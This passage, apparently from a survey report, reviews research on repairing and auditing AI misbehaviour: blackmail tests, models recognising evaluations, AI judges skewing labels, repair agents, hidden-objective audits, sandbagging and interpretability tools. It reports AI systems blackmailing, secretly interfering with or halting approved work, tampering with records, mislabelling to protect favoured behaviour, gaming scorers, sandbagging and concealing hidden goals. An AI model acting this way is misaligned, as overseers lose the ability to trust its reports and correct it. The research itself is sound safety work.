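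Two published examples show the difference. In one, written without the extra instructions, an AI that inspects damaged fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a competitor. It refuses, but most of its answer is about how much better its own inspections are. In the other, written with the instructions, an AI could falsify performance data. It explains why this would be deceptive and against the rules, then plans to document the unfair situation and raise it through proper channels.

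Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. They had turned off the model's separate reasoning text, so "reasons" means the explanation in the reply. The result supports their conclusion, but the extra instructions changed both the explanation and what the model did after declining, such as whether it told anyone about the problem. The change in actions may account for some of the improvement.

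The most efficient training data looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Claude has no tools in them and nothing to gain by misbehaving. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network before a person approves. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains that the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

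About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests.

| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average failure rate on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Declining temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Declining temptations, with better reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
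| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 3 million | About 1% |

Claude wrote the advice data too, drafting a user's problem, revising it and drafting an answer. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the revision of the problem, the failure rate was 2 per cent, which they could not distinguish from the full method's result. Skipping the final rewriting of the answer gave a failure rate of 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The repair therefore depended mostly on the quality of the answers, and training on conversations about ethical dilemmas was not enough by itself.

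### How training can spoil a test

Training on scenarios similar to the tests lowered the failure rate on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a wider set of tests that the researchers kept out of this training. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of that assessment than the models trained on either the small or the large set of temptations.

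Invented numbers show why this is a problem for a developer:

| Model | Blackmail test | Misbehaviour in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 10% |
| Trained on similar temptations | 1% | 10% |
| Trained on advice | 1% | 4% |

A developer who had only the blackmail test would think the last two models were equally good. The model trained on similar temptations is no safer in other situations than the original, but the developer no longer has a bad score as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

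Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on some narrow faults, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's rules. If that trick is the whole problem, the model is repaired once the trick stops working. They treated blackmail as a sign of a much broader problem, so stopping the blackmail alone was not enough.

Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios close to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The released models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of the training less well than the experiments on Sonnet 4 do.

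Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of good behaviour in general, because it trained on similar scenarios. Later models did not, so their scores are stronger evidence, but the huge body of text used in their first stage of training may have included accounts of the test. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for their experiments partly because both had finished that stage before Anthropic published the scenario.

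### Whether a gap in training was the cause

Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. The model's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in its first stage of training. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail test gave it an email account.

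They suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way an AI in science fiction might. In the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude more than it had shaped AI characters in general.

To test the idea further, the researchers tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They generated documents that discussed Claude's constitution in the form of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, and added fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. (The 65 per cent is for blackmail alone, in a model with only basic chat training, so it isn't comparable with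 Sonnet 4's average of 22 per cent on three tests.)

Many of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether these themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

The improvement also lasted through some later training. The researchers prepared several versions of a smaller model, with and without the documents, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would last through long training on something else, such as coding.

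The success of these repairs is only indirect evidence about the cause. If a badly chosen reward had taught the model to blackmail, good examples might have counteracted that too. Anthropic got better evidence by repeating a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. The failure rate fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the training had encouraged the behaviour. This result makes the first explanation less likely, but it is weaker evidence about the second, because the repeated training focused on safety and left out much of the training in other skills. A more direct test would train the same model with and without that other training and compare the blackmail rates.

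OpenAI could identify the reward that favoured goblins, but Anthropic attributes the blackmail to something missing from Claude's training. Moltbook's database was missing access rules, and someone could have checked every table for them. Anthropic can't confirm in the same way that it has closed its gap, because nobody can list every situation an agent might face. It widened the range of its training instead. In one experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations. The model never needed the tools, but it improved slightly faster on the honeypot tests.

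### When a model recognises the test

A good score can also mislead if a model behaves differently in tests. Anthropic's researchers searched Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of internal activity that make it more likely to use particular words later. Patterns linked to "fake" and "fictional" were active as the model read the blackmail emails, before it had written anything. The researchers turned off the patterns associated with tests and fiction and reran the scenario. The blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent, according to Lynch and colleagues.

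This suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on signs that the situation was artificial. But turning off part of a model's activity may disturb it in other ways, so the 7 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail someone in a real office.

Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Practice on thousands of artificial temptations may have taught it to recognise them as well as to decline them, but there is no way to separate the two effects in these results.

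Li and colleagues measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have developed naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The results were summarised by how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would achieve this half the time. The weakest models did so about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best.

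These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. Nobody asks during the blackmail test, so a model that could recognise a test might not do so unprompted, or might do so without changing its behaviour. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Developers can't assume that more safety training will remove every hidden fault, since some behaviours that researchers deliberately implanted in models have survived it.

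### New failures in the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures that the blackmail test would not reveal. They wrote new scenarios and used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI plays the people and systems around the model being tested. Each Claude model they tested was Opus 4.5 or a later model, from after Anthropic had adopted its new training methods.

In one scenario, a model works for an AI company and objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model interfered secretly, but several stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5.

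In another scenario, a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment to himself. Opus 4.8 tampered with company records in 1 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs. This is some evidence that Claude's better behaviour extends beyond blackmail, though the researchers warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed each scenario by trying it on a few models, so a model may have a low rate only because nobody found the version that would make it misbehave.

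Claude did much worse than its competitors as a judge. The researchers gave models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a citizen surveillance system. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. But the researchers also told the judge that transcripts labeled "no" would be used to train future models not to behave that way.

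Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that the opposite label would discourage the behaviour, its error rate on the same transcripts was 3.3 per cent. A stricter definition of following instructions raised the share it labelled correctly to 92.2 per cent. Some other Claude models often declined to answer instead. Under the original definition, an explicit option to decline reduced the wrong labels but did not eliminate them.

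Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had chosen refusals that reflected values Claude models tend to defend. Teaching Claude to reason about ethics may have made it more willing to act on its own judgement in such cases, but nobody has tested this by comparing versions trained with and without the new data.

The errors matter for repair because developers use AI judges to choose training examples and to score the repaired model. Kutasov and colleagues used one to filter their transcripts. If a judge changes its labels to protect behaviour it favours, a failed repair may appear to have worked, or the training data may teach the wrong thing.

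### AI agents that devise repairs

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to devise the repairs. They chose ten known faults, including flattery, deception, unsupported claims and leaks of private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again. They continued until their results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

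The score came from three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the repair had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap (0.45 / 0.60). The researchers combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, although their ordinary average is 0.5. This favours repairs that help on every benchmark, and a repair that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

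The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but could not see the test questions. Another benchmark for each fault was hidden from them entirely. Chen and colleagues also rejected repairs that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best repairs closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring repair also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The repairs selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations run with Petri. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained close to the blackmail test.

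### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose repairs for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents' best repair beat the best human proposal for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people could not see how their ideas performed or revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 repairs for each fault and kept the best. Some of those repairs will have scored high by luck, and choosing the highest score favours them. The researchers acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would let the people revise their proposals too, or count only each agent's first attempt.

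The difference looks especially large for deception in Anthropic's summary, which compares the agents' best repairs with the average of six human proposals. It reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. But it puts the agents' best repair only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one.

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged repair, hoping for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the repairs reported in the results came from these attempts. The reviewer, itself Opus 4.8, found cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, so it might miss an agent that didn't write down what it was doing.

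The researchers also tried a more realistic task. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, before most of that model's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same Petri tests that produced these figures, so they are not held-out results. They also cover only the ten faults, while Anthropic's full training must address many more.

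### Whether a non-expert could delegate a repair

Chen and colleagues have published their tools, and so have Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026). *A3* describes the agent that Zhang, Sleight and Benton built, which fine-tunes away faults such as flattery and political bias with minimal human intervention. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of Claude, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of graphics processors. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results, so a builder might not need to know how to repair a model.

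The builder would still need a model whose weights the agents could retrain, and a way to measure the fault. In the study, researchers chose the benchmarks and checked them extensively before the agents began. Someone whose chatbot flatters people could use existing benchmarks, but the nurse whose appointment chatbot gives bad advice about when to go to the emergency department would probably have to make a new benchmark.

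The nurse could judge the chatbot's advice, but a benchmark also needs enough varied examples, a reliable way to score replies and some protection against repairs that exploit its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues list as future work a tool that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a good test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to repair. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer to automate because benchmarks test whether a repair works. The first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, called the benchmark "objective" and contrasted it with a fallible human. The later version drops that wording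 and limits its title to well-characterised failures. This is more accurate because people still have to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

A non-expert could reduce the risk by withholding some tests from the agents. The nurse could set aside recorded conversations about symptoms that are not in the benchmark, run the repaired chatbot on them several times and ask a colleague to judge the advice without knowing which version produced it. That would probably expose a repair that worked only on the benchmark. It would not reveal side effects in conversations about other topics, such as billing or prescriptions, unless the nurse tested those too.

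## The hidden-objective audit and what access to the weights adds

In each case so far, somebody noticed a system doing something wrong before anyone repaired it. If a model behaves well whenever people question it, they have nothing to notice, so a developer might have to look inside the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then had four teams of researchers try to discover it.

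### A model trained to please its graders

The objective was to score well with reward models, networks that developers train to predict human ratings, even when people would prefer something else. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that Marks and colleagues taught the model about 52 invented biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly favoured chocolate in any recipe and Python variable names in a style that Python programmers normally avoid.

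Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on documents about the biases, then on pairs of replies that taught it to prefer the ones that acted on the biases. Finally, they had another AI try to get it to confess, and trained it to give answers that revealed nothing. Hiding the objective was consistent with it, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to replies admitting that flawed training may affect a model's behaviour.

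The researchers kept five of the biases out of the training conversations. The rebuilt model also began acting on these five more often, although they had appeared only in documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of separate habits.

### What each kind of access revealed

Three of the teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

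The result shows that more access helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, because the successful teams had both. The comparison also depends on a single team that had neither, which may have been unlucky or less skilled.

Conversation alone could reveal information about the hidden objective, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide it when replying as the assistant but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, information about the biases appeared in only 1.2 per cent of samples of the user's side, and in 11.4 per cent of samples in which the model continued a text that described the assistant from outside. At the lower rate, an investigator who draws 100 samples has about a 70 per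 cent chance of getting at least one leak (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰), and must then recognise it among samples that mostly contain nothing useful.

Neither method worked on the rebuilt model, whose leak rate fell to nearly zero after concealment training. Both methods also require control over the labels that mark who is speaking. An ordinary chat window doesn't give that control, so a builder who rents a model may be unable to try either method.

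The training data contained documents that described the biases outright. An investigator who had noticed the model's odd preference for chocolate could search the data for chocolate and might find the explanation. Training data rarely contains such descriptions of real faults. When OpenAI searched its training data for goblins, it found examples of the habit but no explanation.

With access to the weights, researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for patterns of activity linked to the model's hidden objective. They found features that became active when the model was dealing with that objective, even while it answered innocuous questions.

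### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Neither a single number in this list nor a single weight has a clear meaning, because the model uses each one for many purposes at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite these lists in a more readable form. Researchers build and use one in four steps:

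1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to describe each activation as a combination of a few features, chosen from a very large set, and to rebuild the original activation from that description.
3. For each feature, they collect the passages where it is most active, and a person or another AI suggests what the passages have in common.
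4. They test the suggestion on new text, or turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's output changes as expected.

Training balances accuracy against simplicity. A common way to do this is to minimise

cost = rebuilding error + λ × total strength of the active features

where λ (lambda) sets how much simplicity matters. In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three features: "cooking" is (1, 0), "computer code" is (0, 1) and "praise" is (0.6, 0.8). It now has to describe the activation (0.6, 0.8).

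| Description | Rebuilds | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × cooking + 0.8 × code | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| 1.0 × praise | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

Both descriptions are exact, so both have zero rebuilding error. The second has a lower total strength, so training favours it. The example also shows how two numbers can represent three concepts if the model seldom needs several of them at once.

The autoencoder uses a "praise" feature because it makes the description shorter, but the model itself may not treat the text as praise. A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis, and the fourth step matters as much as the training.

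Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had already trained on the ordinary version of Llama, and applied it to their model with the hidden objective. They added up each feature's activation at the point where the model begins a reply, across all their training prompts, and examined the twenty features with the highest totals.

One of these, feature 30277, became active when the model needlessly put a country's population in brackets, wrote unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits have nothing in common except that each follows one of the invented biases. The feature was also active on the training documents about the biases, which suggests that the model had connected the habits with what it had read.

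An auditor who did not already know about the biases might have overlooked this feature. In the ordinary Llama, it responds mostly to chemistry terms and other technical writing, including some on machine learning, so a label based on that text would not have mentioned reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew about the biases before they looked, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

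### Handing the audit to AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, since they know the answer afterwards. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the game to measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that played the same game as the four human teams. The agent could talk to the model, search the training data by meaning and use tools for reading the model's internal activity.

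A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to pursue an early idea for too long. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the data and reading the model's internals were both key to success. But Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so the rates may overstate the agent's ability.

A single model with one hidden behaviour is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining one of two teaching methods (documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it) with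 one of two methods of training the model not to confess.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always talk to the target, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
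|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the target to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the target writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many openings of replies for the target to finish | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, the testing tool described earlier | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the target's internal activity towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools repeatedly got the model to produce text in unusual ways, with a second AI inventing the variations. None of them looked inside the model. When the agent had to invent the variations itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary conversation.

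The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same weaker training. For models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any of these groups as a whole.

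### Why useful evidence did not help

Extra evidence can make an investigator worse. The "honesty" tool often made models falsely confess to faults, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that agents with the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of those with the summaries used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which were unrelated to most of the hidden behaviours.

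In other runs, the evidence was good but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature closely related to this secret, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and failed to discover the cheating.

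Another model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With conversation alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. This is the clearest case of a sparse autoencoder helping, but the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with each of two of the tools that need no access to the model's internals.

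The researchers say that stronger agents may make better use of tools such as features than Haiku 4.5 did. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually over a long training run. If so, internal tools could do even worse on real faults.

Differences in the tools may explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that internal tools were key to the original audit. In that audit, researchers had trained their sparse autoencoder on the documents about the biases, while *AuditBench* used a general one and gave its agent no training data to search. An internal tool may need to be fitted to a particular model before it helps much, which only someone with access to that model's training can do.

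An agent may do better with other methods of reading a model's internals. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words. It beat the other internal methods on three tests with models that kept a secret, and on two of those tests it matched or exceeded the best method based on conversation. In *AuditBench* it was one of the two strongest internal tools and beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

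### What a clean audit is worth

Developers want audits partly so they can claim a model has no hidden goals. Marks suggested to VentureBeat that if people skilled at finding such goals search a model and find none, this "will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often they would find a hidden goal if the model had one.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that auditors never accuse a sound one. In the hardest group in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was about 22 per cent. At that rate, auditors would catch 22 of the 100 faulty models and pass the other 78, along with the 900 sound ones. A model that passed would still have an 8 per cent chance of being faulty (78 / 978), only slightly less than the 10 per cent chance before the audit. In the easiest group, the best tool succeeded about 87 per cent of the time, which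 would reduce the chance to 1.4 per cent (13 / 913).

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group a new commercial model would resemble. An audit that finds nothing could therefore be strong evidence that nothing is hidden, or nearly worthless, depending on the group.

Human auditors still have an advantage over automated ones. In a blind test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an auditing agent correctly identified which of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The agent's own report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with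 the most worrying scores. The models had not been trained in concealment, so the test was easier than the one Marks and colleagues had set.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can on a test. Conversation alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Sparse autoencoders were useful but "fragile and easily confused", as were probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues explored several of the promising techniques only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The game had ten models and one team of investigators, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

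### Following one answer through a model

Finding a feature shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model used it for a particular answer. Anyone trying to repair that answer needs to know whether the model used the information. Researchers can find out by changing the model's internal activity and watching the output, a method called activation patching.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give an example with Llama 3.1 70B. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

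1. Run the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations.
2. Run the Colosseum sentence and confirm that the answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again. At layer 20, on the last token of "Colosseum", replace the activation with the one saved from the word "Tower".

The model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris". Everything else in the sentence is the same, so the activation at that place was enough to change the answer.

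Another technique, the logit lens, gives a rough idea of what the activation contained. A model normally converts its activations into a prediction of the next token only after the last layer, but the logit lens applies that conversion earlier. For the activation at "Tower", it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so the model seems to have linked the tower to its country and city by layer 20.

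The conclusion covers only one layer and one token in one pair of sentences, and the same information may also be present elsewhere. Researchers normally repeat the swap across many layers, tokens and sentences before claiming anything general.

Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that Anthropic's researchers had announced, in March 2025, what they called a fundamental breakthrough in understanding how models form their answers. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contributed to one answer. Each point is an active feature, and each arrow shows how strongly that feature influenced a later one or the final word. For the Colosseum sentence, the graph might have an arrow from a feature for the monument to one for Italy, another from Italy to "Rome", and a separate path to "Rome" from the word "city". Researchers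 can then suppress the Italy feature and check whether "Rome" becomes less likely.

Researchers must choose which places to test by patching, and a graph can suggest them. But each graph describes one answer to one input, while builders usually complain about a tendency. For example, a chatbot may turn curt in one refund conversation out of twenty, and the curtness may not lie in any single word of a fifty-word reply. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, note that many studies of this kind examine the prediction of a single token, and that the findings may not carry over to longer text.

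### How far researchers should try to read

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 for learning to read models thoroughly. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues have argued for partial, practical aims instead. Neither side can currently read a whole large model.

Thoroughness matters most where behaviour is least informative. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and no number of good answers can rule this out. Orgad and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully establish a model's aims from its behaviour alone. They ask whether anyone who does not understand how a model makes decisions can credibly claim that it has no capacity to deceive.

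Orgad and colleagues mostly support the practical side, however. They propose judging research on reading models by whether somebody can use the results. Much of it currently fails that test. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not leading clearly enough to action. Orgad and colleagues also cite the AxBench comparison, in which prompting and fine-tuning often changed a model's behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internals.

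Researchers can check, repair or edit a model without fully understanding it. Anthropic's researchers needed to read only a few patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cast doubt on its good score in the blackmail test. Other researchers have used a single feature to diagnose and repair a fine-tuned model, and have altered stored facts by calculating changes to the weights.

For repair, the evidence favours the practical side. An auditor needs only a good lead, which ordinary behavioural tests can confirm or reject, and every successful audit described here worked roughly this way. The same evidence gives little support for certifying that a model is free of hidden faults. Partial reading may miss a fault just as conversation does, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that it often would. Thorough reading might solve this, but nobody has shown that it can be done for a large model.

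### PatchLens and readers without training

Most tools for reading models assume that users can program and know how a language model works inside. They also usually require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on most leading commercial models. PatchLens, by Lincroft and colleagues, requires no programming. It runs in a web browser and connects to open models on a shared research service, so users don't need powerful computers of their own.

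The screen shows a grid with a row for each token of a sentence and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word that the logit lens ranks highest there, and clicking the cell shows the other candidates. To swap activations, as in the Colosseum experiment, a person drags a cell from one sentence's grid to the other's. A new grid then shows how the answer changed.

Lincroft and colleagues designed it after watching 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens through code. One student gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This might be a trace of a stereotype, but the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". The students found it fairly easy to write an interesting prompt but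 harder to design an experiment that could support a general claim.

The researchers then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that illustrates the parts of a language model. They recruited people with no formal background in AI, randomly assigned each to one of the tools, and analysed the results of 61 of them.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
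|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mental demand, out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in correct answers could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer for PatchLens to 0.34 more. The interval rules out a substantial advantage for PatchLens on this test, but not a sizeable disadvantage. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

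PatchLens users experimented far more than the other group and found the work less demanding, but the study did not find that they became better judges of their own knowledge. They rated their understanding slightly higher while answering fewer questions correctly, although the difference in ratings could also be chance. An easy tool may leave people overconfident, which would be a problem for a builder deciding whether a repair had worked.

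The questions covered general facts, such as that a model writes one token at a time and that a confident answer may be wrong. None required people to find or repair a fault, so PatchLens shows promise for teaching but is still untested for diagnosis. It also works best when the answer is a single predictable word, and most complaints about chatbots involve other kinds of answers.

### Explanations for different people

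A builder may not need to see activations. Orgad and colleagues argue that an explanation should suit the person who has to act on it. A developer can use details of a model's mechanism to change its design or training. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on something medically relevant, and gains little from a map of the pixels that influenced it. A policymaker needs a summary of how fair the whole system is, or whether it complies with the law.

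Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with such explanations. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that places pupils in computer science courses. The researchers grouped the information participants wanted into 12 kinds and listed 60 actions participants might take in response. Some of these actions were outside the AI system, such as phoning a pharmacist or speaking to a pupil's caregiver about a decision.

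One doctor wanted to see which variables the system had used, but struggled to name anything they would do with the answer. The doctor said, "I think I would trust the application more." More trust is a good result only if the explanation is accurate and the system deserves that trust. The participants were looking at a non-working mockup, so the study recorded what they expected to do, not whether an explanation improved their decisions.

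The nurse with the appointment chatbot is in a similar position. The nurse could not learn from a list of features whether the chatbot sends people with chest pain to the emergency department. A sentence such as "the advice changes when the patient mentions anxiety" would be more useful, because the nurse could write twenty pairs of messages about chest pain that differ only in whether they mention anxiety, and compare the replies. An engineer or an AI agent might have got the sentence from the weights, but the nurse could check it without seeing them.

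## Fine-tuning on insecure code and the repair of its effects

A builder can change a model's weights without being a model developer. OpenAI, for example, sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a file of example conversations, pays for the training and can then use an altered copy of the model, but never sees the weights. Builders can also download an open model and fine-tune it themselves, though having the weights doesn't tell them what changed besides the behaviour they wanted.

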